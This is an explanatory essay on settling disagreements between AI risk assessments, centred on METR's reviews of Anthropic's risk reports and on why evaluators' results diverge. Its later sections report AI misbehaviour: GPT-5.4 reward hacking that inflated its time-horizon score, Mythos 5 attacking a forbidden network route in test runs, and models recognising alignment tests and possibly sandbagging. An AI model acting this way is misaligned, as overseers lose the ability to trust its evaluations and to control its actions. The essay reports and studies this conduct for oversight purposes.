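# Adjudicating disagreement between competing AI risk assessments

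## What do AI risk assessments claim, and how can two of them conflict?

An AI risk assessment is a reasoned judgment, with supporting evidence, of how likely an AI system is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. Several kinds of organisation now assess the same AI models, and they sometimes reach different conclusions. They can also agree on the size of a risk but disagree about whether the evidence establishes it. In May 2026, for example, the outside reviewer METR (2026) accepted a developer's conclusion that a certain catastrophic risk from its models was very low, but found the developer's evidence inadequate to establish this.

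Adjudicating such a disagreement means working out exactly what the parties dispute, then applying a procedure that can reveal a mistake on either side. The appropriate procedure depends on who made the assessments and what kind of result each one produced.

### Who assesses, and what they deliver

Developers assess their own models first. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual process. An internal team tests a new model and concludes whether it has crossed a capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards or further review. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Some developers also publish a risk report, which states how much risk they think their models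 pose and argues for that conclusion.

Third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or check its claims, often deliver a score. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists outside tests of GPT-5, including a virology test from SecureBio and METR's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model finishes about half the time. Government institutes test models too. The UK's AI Security Institute runs them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for the model to attack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) counts these ranges as a step towards more realistic evaluation.

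A red team is a group of people assigned to look for failures or ways to cause harm. It reports the failures it finds, such as a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. One such prompt is enough to disprove the claim that the safeguards always hold. Finding no failures shows much less, because even expert teams might miss a novel attack, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges.

Forecasters give probabilities. A good forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should occur. At the workshop of 22 experts that Jackson and colleagues drew on, some participants thought that good generalist forecasters could rival specialists on certain estimates. Others doubted that they could do so on questions as technical as how much a model helps with one step of a cyberattack,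 and the question is still open.

These outputs have no common unit. A model could score 80% on a virology test and have a safeguard that a red team can get round, while the developer is right that the model is below its biological threshold and a forecaster is right to put the chance of an AI-assisted outbreak within a year at 1%.

Many of the numbers depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and computing effort that a team uses to draw out what a model can do. (Risk modellers also use the word to mean questioning experts.) A test score therefore records what one team got out of the model. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that testers may allow a model less computing effort, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its later users will have.

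Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. An uplift figure means little unless the reader knows who those people are, because advice that a specialist already knows may help a beginner a lot. When OpenAI asked biology specialists to try their own scenarios on a model, it had them score how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

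### Checking the developer's reasoning, or starting afresh

The Frontier Model Forum describes different jobs an outsider can do for the same developer. In confirmation, the outsider checks whether the developer's tests and arguments are accurate, complete and sound. In robustness work, the outsider applies methods of its own choosing to the model. In supplementation, outside experts lend skills or labour to the developer's team and might not judge any claims.

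An external review is an outsider's critique of a developer's existing risk report, while an independent assessment is an outsider's own assessment of the risks. METR does both, and lists its reviews of developers' risk assessments separately from its own evaluation reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an independent assessment of the risks from several companies' internal use of AI.

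If a reviewer rejects the developer's evidence, that doesn't show that the risk is high, because the developer's conclusion may be true even if it is badly supported. An independent assessor who reaches a different answer makes a competing claim, but the disagreement alone doesn't show whether the developer made a mistake, or where.

Reviews also vary in what they can catch. Reviewers who rerun the developer's tests may find coding errors, biased scoring, or results that change when someone rewords a prompt, but they need a lot of time and a nearly identical version of the model. Reviewers who only read the test designs can notice that a hacking exercise rewards puzzle-solving more than real offensive skill, but they will miss faults that appear only when the test runs. Others check whether the results support the conclusion, and a typical flaw they can find is treating missing evidence of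 danger as evidence of safety. These reviewers work from documents, which may describe how a safeguard was meant to work rather than how it actually works.

Sometimes outside review is the only practical way to check an assessment. To estimate what a malicious user could do with its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained versions to be as dangerous as it could make them. Few organisations outside the large laboratories have the infrastructure to repeat that work, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its methods. It changed its training process in response to some of their recommendations and explained why it did not adopt the others.

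External assessors are not always independent of the developer. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes veto publication. OpenAI reviews and approves its assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy, whereas the companies in METR's early-2026 exercise had no right to approve METR's report on the industry. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors" at the company. NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised.

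### Four kinds of conflict

Two assessments of the same risk can conflict over measured facts, the inference from those facts to risk, the wording of a threshold, or how much risk is acceptable. A procedure that settles one kind of conflict may not help with another.

The simplest conflicts are over measured facts. For example, a developer counts a blank survey answer as a "no" and the reviewer counts it as missing. METR found this mistake in the review mentioned above. Going back to the data or running the test again can settle such a conflict, and usually takes little effort if both sides can see the data.

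Assessors can also agree on every measurement but draw different conclusions. For example, two teams might accept that a model knows a great deal about pathogens, but only one concludes that it would help somebody build a weapon. Jackson and colleagues stress that a capability is a source of risk, while the harm depends on who attacks, whom they attack, and how well the target defends itself.

A small modelling choice can make two risk estimates differ widely. Suppose an attack has three steps, and an attacker with the model has a one-in-two chance of completing each. The whole attack succeeds one time in eight if the steps are independent, but one time in two if a single underlying skill decides all three. Most current risk models assume independence. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption is rarely justified, since a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading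 detection. Modelling the connections is laborious, though, because five quantities have ten pairwise correlations to estimate, and ten quantities have forty-five. The remedy for this kind of conflict is research in which the parties write out each step of their reasoning, find the step where they disagree, and test it, for instance with a controlled study of uplift.

Two risk assessments can conflict over wording even when they rely on the same evidence. For example, two assessors might read the same study, in which novices with the model complete twice as many steps of a laboratory task as novices without it, and only one of them might call this "meaningful uplift". Developers' thresholds use similar phrases, which Jackson and colleagues judge too imprecise for consistent enforcement. Because more testing will not settle such a conflict, somebody has to define the phrase, preferably with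 a number and before the results come in, when neither side knows which definition will favor it.

Assessors can also disagree about acceptable risk. Two of them might agree that the yearly chance of a disaster is one in 10,000, but only one would release the model. Experiments can't settle this, so the parties have to bargain, or someone with authority has to decide. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation, the US regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Frontier AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. Some companies will not release a model that crosses a threshold, while others require a further set of safeguards.

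Some evidence on which kinds of disagreement are common comes from podcast interviews rather than risk assessments. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI risk, and sorted their premises into facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and evaluations. (Forecasts and causal beliefs both belong to inference in the scheme above.) On existential risk, 40% of the root disagreements between optimists and pessimists concerned causal beliefs, 26% concerned forecasts and 19% concerned current facts. The figure for current facts was about half their share of the premises.

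The study looked at podcast guests arguing about human extinction, and evaluators arguing about a test result would probably disagree more about measurement. Still, the study makes it doubtful that better data alone would end the larger disputes. It matches remedies to causes in much the same way, with evidence and critical tests for disagreements over forecasts and causal beliefs, and translation or negotiation for disagreements over definitions and values.

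Real disputes often mix several kinds of disagreement. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, includes an invented example in which three of eight members of a safety team dissent from a "Medium Risk" rating. One of them finds the qualitative observations from an uplift task more worrying than the numbers, and wants a higher rating as a precaution. This objection is partly an inference and partly a view about acceptable risk. Another forecasts that improvements made after training will take the model over the threshold sooner than the team projects.

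In the example, an outside panel backs the majority two to one. The company's leaders keep the rating but shorten the interval to the next evaluation and add monitoring. Such a vote produces a decision without showing whether the forecast was sound, though the earlier re-evaluation might help determine that.

### Answers to different questions

Some conclusions about AI risk that seem to conflict can both be true. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and had language models judge whether one speaker could consistently hold both. The models judged 82% of the pairs on existential risk to be incompatible, but only 37% on employment and 26% on human relationships.

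The same thing happens with technical assessments. OpenAI gave some outside testers versions of its models with and without safeguards. A finding that a model gives dangerous help without safeguards is compatible with a finding that the public product refuses to. An assessment of one model on its release date also covers something different from an assessment of everything a company runs internally over several months. In a June progress report, METR (2026) called the second approach much more promising for studying risks from misalignment (AI systems acting on aims their developers did not intend).

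Estimates may also differ in whether they are meant as a minimum or a worst case. A model built from a handful of attack scenarios leaves out every other route to harm, so its total is best read as a minimum. Jackson and colleagues consider such a figure useful for comparing safeguards but poorly suited to showing that a system is safe, which calls for an estimate closer to the worst case. One assessment can therefore report a low minimum and another a high worst case for the same system, and both can be correct.

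### Why the outcome seldom settles it

In many fields, people can eventually judge between rival assessments by comparing them with what happened. Insurers, for example, can check a flood model against flood records. Jackson and colleagues explain that nobody can check AI risk models this way, because the catastrophes they model have not occurred and records of near misses are poor.

The rarity of catastrophes alone makes it impractical to settle a disagreement between risk assessments by waiting to see whether one occurs. Suppose one assessor puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year, another puts it at 0.1%, and ten years pass without one. Under the higher estimate, the probability of that outcome was about 90%, and under the lower estimate it was about 99%. The ten years therefore favour the lower estimate by odds of only 1.1 to 1. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 250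 years without a catastrophe for the odds to reach 10 to 1.

Safeguards further undermine the comparison. If a developer restricts its model because of an alarming assessment and no attack follows, nobody learns whether the alarm was justified. The spread of AI also affects the baseline, since uplift is measured against what people achieve without AI. Jackson and colleagues warn that reliable data on this become harder to get as attackers adopt AI in ways that outsiders cannot see.

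Researchers can still partly check a risk model. They can run a randomised trial on one link of its causal chain and compare the result with the model's figure for that link. They can also vary an uncertain input to see whether the conclusion changes; if it hardly does, an error in that input matters less. Jackson and colleagues recommend both checks but acknowledge that a risk model can be stable and coherent and still misrepresent the world.

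The fairest test available for a procedure that settles these conflicts is whether it exposes errors that people can verify now, such as a miscount, a test of the wrong skill, or an unstated assumption. Checking whether it picked the right side is usually impossible, because in most cases nobody will find out which side was right. Checking whether it produced agreement is not enough, because two assessors can talk each other into the same mistake. Looking for verifiable errors is also imperfect, since some errors are trivial and a procedure can find many while missing an important one.

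## Where have Anthropic and its outside reviewer METR disagreed?

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has reviewed risk reports from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, since October 2025. It has mostly agreed with the company that catastrophic risk was low or very low, but has disagreed about the arguments and data behind that conclusion. In May 2026, METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. In November 2026, they also disagreed about whether Anthropic had already crossed one of its own capability thresholds.

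### The pilot of October 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the company's first risk report and a practice run for a document that its safety policy would require once its models became more capable. It rated sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, as very low but not completely negligible for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by an internal team and one by METR.

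Anthropic made three general claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at very complex tasks, it could not reliably conceal its reasoning while attempting them, and it probably had no stable dangerous goals. Anthropic then examined nine routes to catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and sample data from earlier tests. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm and questioned key employees.

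METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic about all nine routes but only "mostly" agreed with the second and third claims. METR's main objection was that the evidence covered complex deception better than simpler kinds of misaligned reasoning, which Anthropic's tests might not have revealed. METR considered such reasoning unlikely in Opus 4 and did not think it would create a significant risk of sabotage. This was a conflict over inference, since both sides had much the same evidence but disagreed about how much could be concluded from it. They also disagreed partly about wording, because METR wanted Anthropic to specify which tasks counted as complex, for example by giving their length.

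METR had some smaller, more specific objections. Anthropic had cited Opus 4's weakness against prompt injection (instructions planted in the text a model reads) as a sign of its limited ability. METR thought this was barely evidence of how reliably the model could do complex work. METR also found it plausible that Opus 4 could reliably finish hour-long software tasks with a very expensive set-up, such as a vote among 1,000 attempts. An experiment could settle this, but METR did not think the answer would matter much, because a model that could do such tasks would still be far too weak to pose a sabotage risk.

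METR graded its objections by whether they threatened the report's main conclusion, and none of those it published did. An earlier draft of the review raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version raised 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so the totals don't show exactly how many of the earlier ones Anthropic fixed. Bowman and colleagues wrote that the drafting and the two reviews led them to revise their account of the threats substantially, and supported changes to how Anthropic trains models.

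Anthropic did not accept every criticism. Bowman and colleagues thought more time and discussion would have resolved some disagreements, but they preferred to publish rather than wait for consensus. Readers could therefore see which objections remained after the revisions.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on what it had removed from the public version. METR judged the redactions by four tests:

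- **Scope:** how much the company removed, and what kind of material it was.
- **Justification:** whether METR accepted the company's public reasons.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether any redaction mattered to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

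The pilot did well on all four. Anthropic had redacted relatively little, marked each redaction, and given reasons that METR accepted. METR asked for one addition, a summary of how Anthropic had ruled out dramatic differences in capability between successive models, and Anthropic supplied part of it. METR considered the remaining redactions on this point appropriate and said they were the only ones that mattered to its own assessment.

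### The Opus 4.6 report

METR reviewed two versions of the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3, 2026. It recommended that readers use the first review because it covered the report as METR had originally received it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again discussed the redactions and agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible.

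This time METR mainly doubted whether Anthropic's alignment assessment, the set of tests meant to detect misaligned behaviour, was sensitive enough. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which weakens the result. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviours that the assessment had missed, and suspected that there might be others. Anthropic could check the known behaviours directly, but the number of others has to be inferred, and METR recommended further research on it.

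METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of ability. So the two organisations agreed about the risk partly for different reasons. A few weeks without an incident is weak evidence about rare catastrophes, but better evidence that Anthropic had not overlooked a spectacular ability. Much of that evidence also accumulated after Anthropic wrote the February 11 version, so METR was not endorsing the company's original argument when it agreed about the risk.

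### The staff survey

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covered more kinds of risk. In one section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR accepted this conclusion but wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support it.

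Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR criticised the number of people surveyed, the coarseness of the questions and their framing. Each of these can distort a result. In a survey of ten people, for example, one changed answer moves the result by ten percentage points. If a question allows only "yes" or "no", someone who thinks a model can do 90% of a job gives the same answer as someone who thinks it can do none.

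METR also found the miscounted blank answer described earlier, which was a disagreement about a measured fact. Its other criticisms were about inference, so correcting the count would not have answered them, though a larger survey with finer-grained questions might.

METR published its original review together with an updated one that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make to the report. In the updated review, METR still found the evidence inadequate. A company can therefore correct particular faults without resolving the main objection, which is a reason not to judge a review only by how many corrections follow it.

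### Had AI doubled the pace of research?

The longest dispute began with Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), published in August 2026. The report lists an updated threshold for automating AI research among the changes to the company's safety policy. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, quoted the threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves and researchers struggle to add safeguards. Anthropic reported that it had not reached the threshold but was less confident of this than before.

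METR reviewed the report in two stages, with very different access to internal material. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. For the section on automated research, Anthropic gave METR both the internal version and a large amount of internal data.

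The private report was less categorical than the public one about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, compares the two. The public report said that AI was making the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report put the central estimate just under 2 and said it was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

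METR did its own calculation with the private figures. As Brinsa reports, one important indicator came out at 1.97 times the old pace, and METR thought that calling this about two would have been more informative than calling it below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

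A difference of 0.03 matters this much only because the threshold requires a yes or a no. Suppose two assessors estimate the acceleration at 1.97 and 2.03, each with a standard error of 0.3, meaning the true figure lies within 0.3 of the estimate about two times in three. The first assessor puts the chance that the pace has doubled at 46%, and the second puts it at 54%. If both must say whether it has doubled, the first answers "no" and the second answers "yes". A third assessor, whose estimate is 1.4 with the same standard error, puts the chance at only about 2% but gives the same answer as the first.

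By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's public and private statements could both be true, since an event with a 46% chance is plausible but slightly more likely not to have happened. The August dispute was therefore mostly about wording, in particular whether "crossing a threshold" means that the company's best estimate has passed it or that the company can no longer confidently rule this out. The public report used the first meaning and METR used the second.

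The second rule suits an early warning better, because by the time the best estimate reaches 2, there is already about an even chance that the true figure is higher. But a company following this rule will sometimes take precautions before it needs to. How many of these false alarms to accept depends on how much risk is acceptable, which can't be determined by measuring research speed.

### How METR reached its own estimate

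METR also independently assessed how fast Anthropic was improving its models in October 2026, three months after the date its review covered. The October figure alone therefore can't show that the August report was wrong about July. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

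Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said it would not be surprised if the factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, whose results can be graded, and not tasks like choosing a promising research question, which are much harder to grade.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that they rose about 1.9 times as fast afterward (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include.

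The result also depends on an assumption about how difficulty is distributed among the test tasks. Suppose a new model solves ten problems that its predecessor could not. The size of the advance depends on how much harder those problems are than the ones the old model solved, which the analyst can't tell from a benchmark score and has to assume. When METR varied this assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

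A further calculation, which included models from all developers, gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The practical size of these differences is clearer as months of progress at the old rate, which are the estimates multiplied by twelve.

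| METR's calculation | Pace relative to March 2024 to October 2025 | Old-rate progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 | 23 months |
| 95% interval of the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 months |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 months |

The low end of the range implies almost no change in Anthropic's pace, while the high end implies almost three years of progress in one year. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gave only "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". METR based its headline judgment on other evidence as well as the index, and some of that other evidence is secret.

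Private data also changed the published estimates. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces them from at least 1.5 in the documentation for one Anthropic model to about 1.7 in that for another, and then to METR's 1.9, which included newer unreleased models. The unreleased models make it less plausible that scores jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and otherwise rose at the old rate, as a sceptic could argue from public models alone.

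It is unclear exactly how much the pace has changed. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used an AI model to redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matched the points quite well. This was a quick replotting, not a full reanalysis, but it matters for forecasting because a one-off jump raises the average pace for the year without continuing into the next. Later models could help decide between the two descriptions.

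METR then had to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR called this figure subjective and substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

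### Faster researchers and faster progress

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the staff were right, Anthropic would not necessarily be improving its models 12 times faster, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a long training run.

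METR had made its own estimate of researcher uplift in July, based on Anthropic's report that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. All the standard economic models METR tried implied that a researcher's total output had more than doubled (METR, 2026). In the Cobb-Douglas model, for example, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, eight times as much code multiplies total output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. METR assumed that each line of code was as useful and concise as before, which may well be false when AI writes most of it.

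In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), a METR employee who did not work on the assessment, describes how the two kinds of number might fit together. She treats a model's capability as depending on the computation used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to grow more than twice as fast as before to double the overall pace. For example, if computation and efficiency used to contribute equally, efficiency must now grow three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

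Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, if the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour productivity must rise by the square of the desired improvement. A two- to threefold improvement therefore requires labour to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that this is close to what staff reported in the polls.

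Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, and a loose poll is weak support for it. But the model shows why METR's July estimate did not contradict Anthropic's August statement, "not yet by a factor of 2". On Cotra's assumptions, if researchers are twice as productive, efficiency improves about 1.4 times as fast. If efficiency and computation previously contributed equally to progress, the overall pace then rises by a factor of only about 1.2.

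### Has Anthropic crossed the threshold?

Cotra argued on November 6 that the threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy had been met. By Cotra's summary, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to be advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that this is due to AI automating the research, rather than to more computation or other inputs. Cotra read METR's figure of "around twice" as meeting the first condition, and its judgment that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration as meeting the second.

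The second condition is easier to satisfy, because it requires only that AI be a plausible cause, and METR considered it the probable one. It is less clear whether the first is met. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, while the condition refers to overall capabilities. METR's starting period may also be the wrong one. Progress at Anthropic was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, and a comparison with a faster earlier period would give a smaller ratio. But AI may already have been helping somewhat during METR's starting period, in which case a comparison with research done almost entirely by people could give a larger ratio.

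The phrase "due to AI" is also ambiguous. If the overall pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it by a factor of 1.8. This would meet the two conditions Cotra describes, but not a stricter threshold that required AI to double the pace by itself. Readers could easily infer the stricter threshold from the public sentence in the August report about AI making research faster but not by a factor of 2.

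Cotra's conclusion is therefore reasonable, but it depends on how one reads the policy as well as on METR's measurements. Cotra reasoned from the public report and had not seen the redacted evidence. More data on research speed would narrow the estimate, but Anthropic would still have to say what the threshold covers and how sure it must be before declaring the threshold crossed.

Anthropic's public position was moving in the same direction. In the first week of November, in the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Its remaining disagreement with Cotra was over whether it might soon meet the threshold or already had. METR's interval is too wide to place the crossing in a particular month.

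### The redacted evidence

METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But it disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

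The pilot's four tests show how much changed in a year. In 2025 Anthropic removed a few technical details, and METR agreed with its reasons. In 2026 Anthropic removed most of the best evidence, which bore directly on METR's conclusions. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, according to Brinsa, and said readers now had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit, because a method that makes AI research much faster could also help a less careful competitor. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, made this argument in a post on X and also called the details commercially sensitive. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. But the argument is strongest when research is accelerating fastest, which is also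 when outsiders most need to verify the claim.

The redacted evidence would not necessarily make the case stronger. Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that it would, but METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Outsiders can recalculate parts of the benchmark analysis, as dprkay did, but they cannot check most of the grounds for METR's 80% figure or find out why some members of the team dissented.

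METR's access was also limited. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, although METR got more access overall than it had expected. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to use the unreleased models. It could therefore check Anthropic's reasoning and reanalyse the data, but it might have missed a fault in how Anthropic originally ran a benchmark.

Some outsiders have tried to obtain the missing evidence. Mowshowitz endorsed a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic. In Britain, the chair of the House of Commons committee on business and science wrote to the company about the redactions on November 27. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She said the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the unredacted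 report or the omitted information.

White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing. The letter did not mention the early-warning threshold or the wording of the August report. By then Anthropic and METR roughly agreed about the pace of research in October. That agreement is useful but is not independent confirmation, because METR's estimate relied heavily on data Anthropic supplied.

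## Why do competent evaluators reach different answers about the same model?

Evaluators who gather their own evidence have more room to disagree than METR had when it worked largely from Anthropic's data. Each chooses the model version, the tools it gets, the tasks and what counts as success, and any of these choices can change the result. Two careful teams can therefore publish different answers about the same model without either making a mistake.

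### Which model, and how much of it the evaluator sees

A model's name can cover several systems. Outside evaluators may get an early version or, as in some of OpenAI's tests, one without the safeguards that customers get. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability, in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the model without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models.

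Evaluators also have different access to information, and even one evaluator's access can change between assessments. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, with little extra information from Anthropic. Its September assessment of the successor, Mythos 5.1, relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member, all supplied by Anthropic. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. An outsider without that relationship would have had to judge Mythos 5.1 from other evidence, and could reasonably have reached a different view.

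Some evaluators can read a model's reasoning, while others see only its answers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Apollo let the model know that high scores might lead the developer to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples, and none of the comparison samples, its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have had a reassuring result, but Apollo also had to consider whether the model would have behaved as well if it had suspected nothing.

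### How hard the evaluator tries

A model working on a long task needs software, called a harness, that supplies tools, keeps track of earlier steps and retries failed ones. Evaluators also set a budget, usually in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. According to OpenAI, when AISI raised the budget on its simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A team that stopped at 10 million tokens would have reported a lower score for the same model, and neither budget was large enough to find the model's limit.

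The number of attempts an evaluator allows can matter even more. If a model solves a task one time in five and its attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time. One evaluator could correctly report 20% and another 89%. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill, counting a single attempt at each task. When it recalculated to allow several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72.

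An outside evaluator sometimes gets better performance from a model than its developer does. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks designed by METR, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for its own Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had earlier measured 0.51 on the same subset. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable, so some of the gap may come from differences in scoring.

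Evaluators also have different purposes. When METR estimates time horizons, it keeps its set-up much the same from model to model so that it can compare them fairly. Someone who wants to know the worst that a determined attacker could do should instead tune the harness to the model and spend a lot. OpenAI recommends that reports state which kind of claim they support. It also asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its own coding tool, and advises them on getting the best performance. This probably prevents some underestimates, but it also makes the evaluators' methods less independent of OpenAI.

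If a team tunes its prompts until a model passes certain tasks, and then reports the score on those same tasks, the score will overstate the model's ability. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes keeping one set of tasks for tuning and another for the test.

### Which tasks, and who marks them

METR meant its 38 tasks to give a quick upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do, but the model did too well for them to set one. METR said it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. It still concluded, based on the scores, past trends and information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. An evaluator who weighed that evidence differently might not have reached the same conclusion.

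Two teams that both report on "cyber capability" may also disagree because they tested different skills. UK AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between branches of hacking, so a low score in one branch is weak evidence about the others.

Some tasks are broken. In several of the challenges AISI set in July 2026, the instructions ruled out the network that the intended solution needed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with these instructions. A model that obeyed them could not have solved the challenge as designed, so it would have scored lower on a test of hacking skill for following the rules.

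Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a success. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. People who read the transcripts then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, OpenAI reports, the estimate for the same model fell to about 6 hours. UK AISI also reads transcripts by hand to keep cheating from inflating its published scores, but it can say only that it knows of no cheating that got through.

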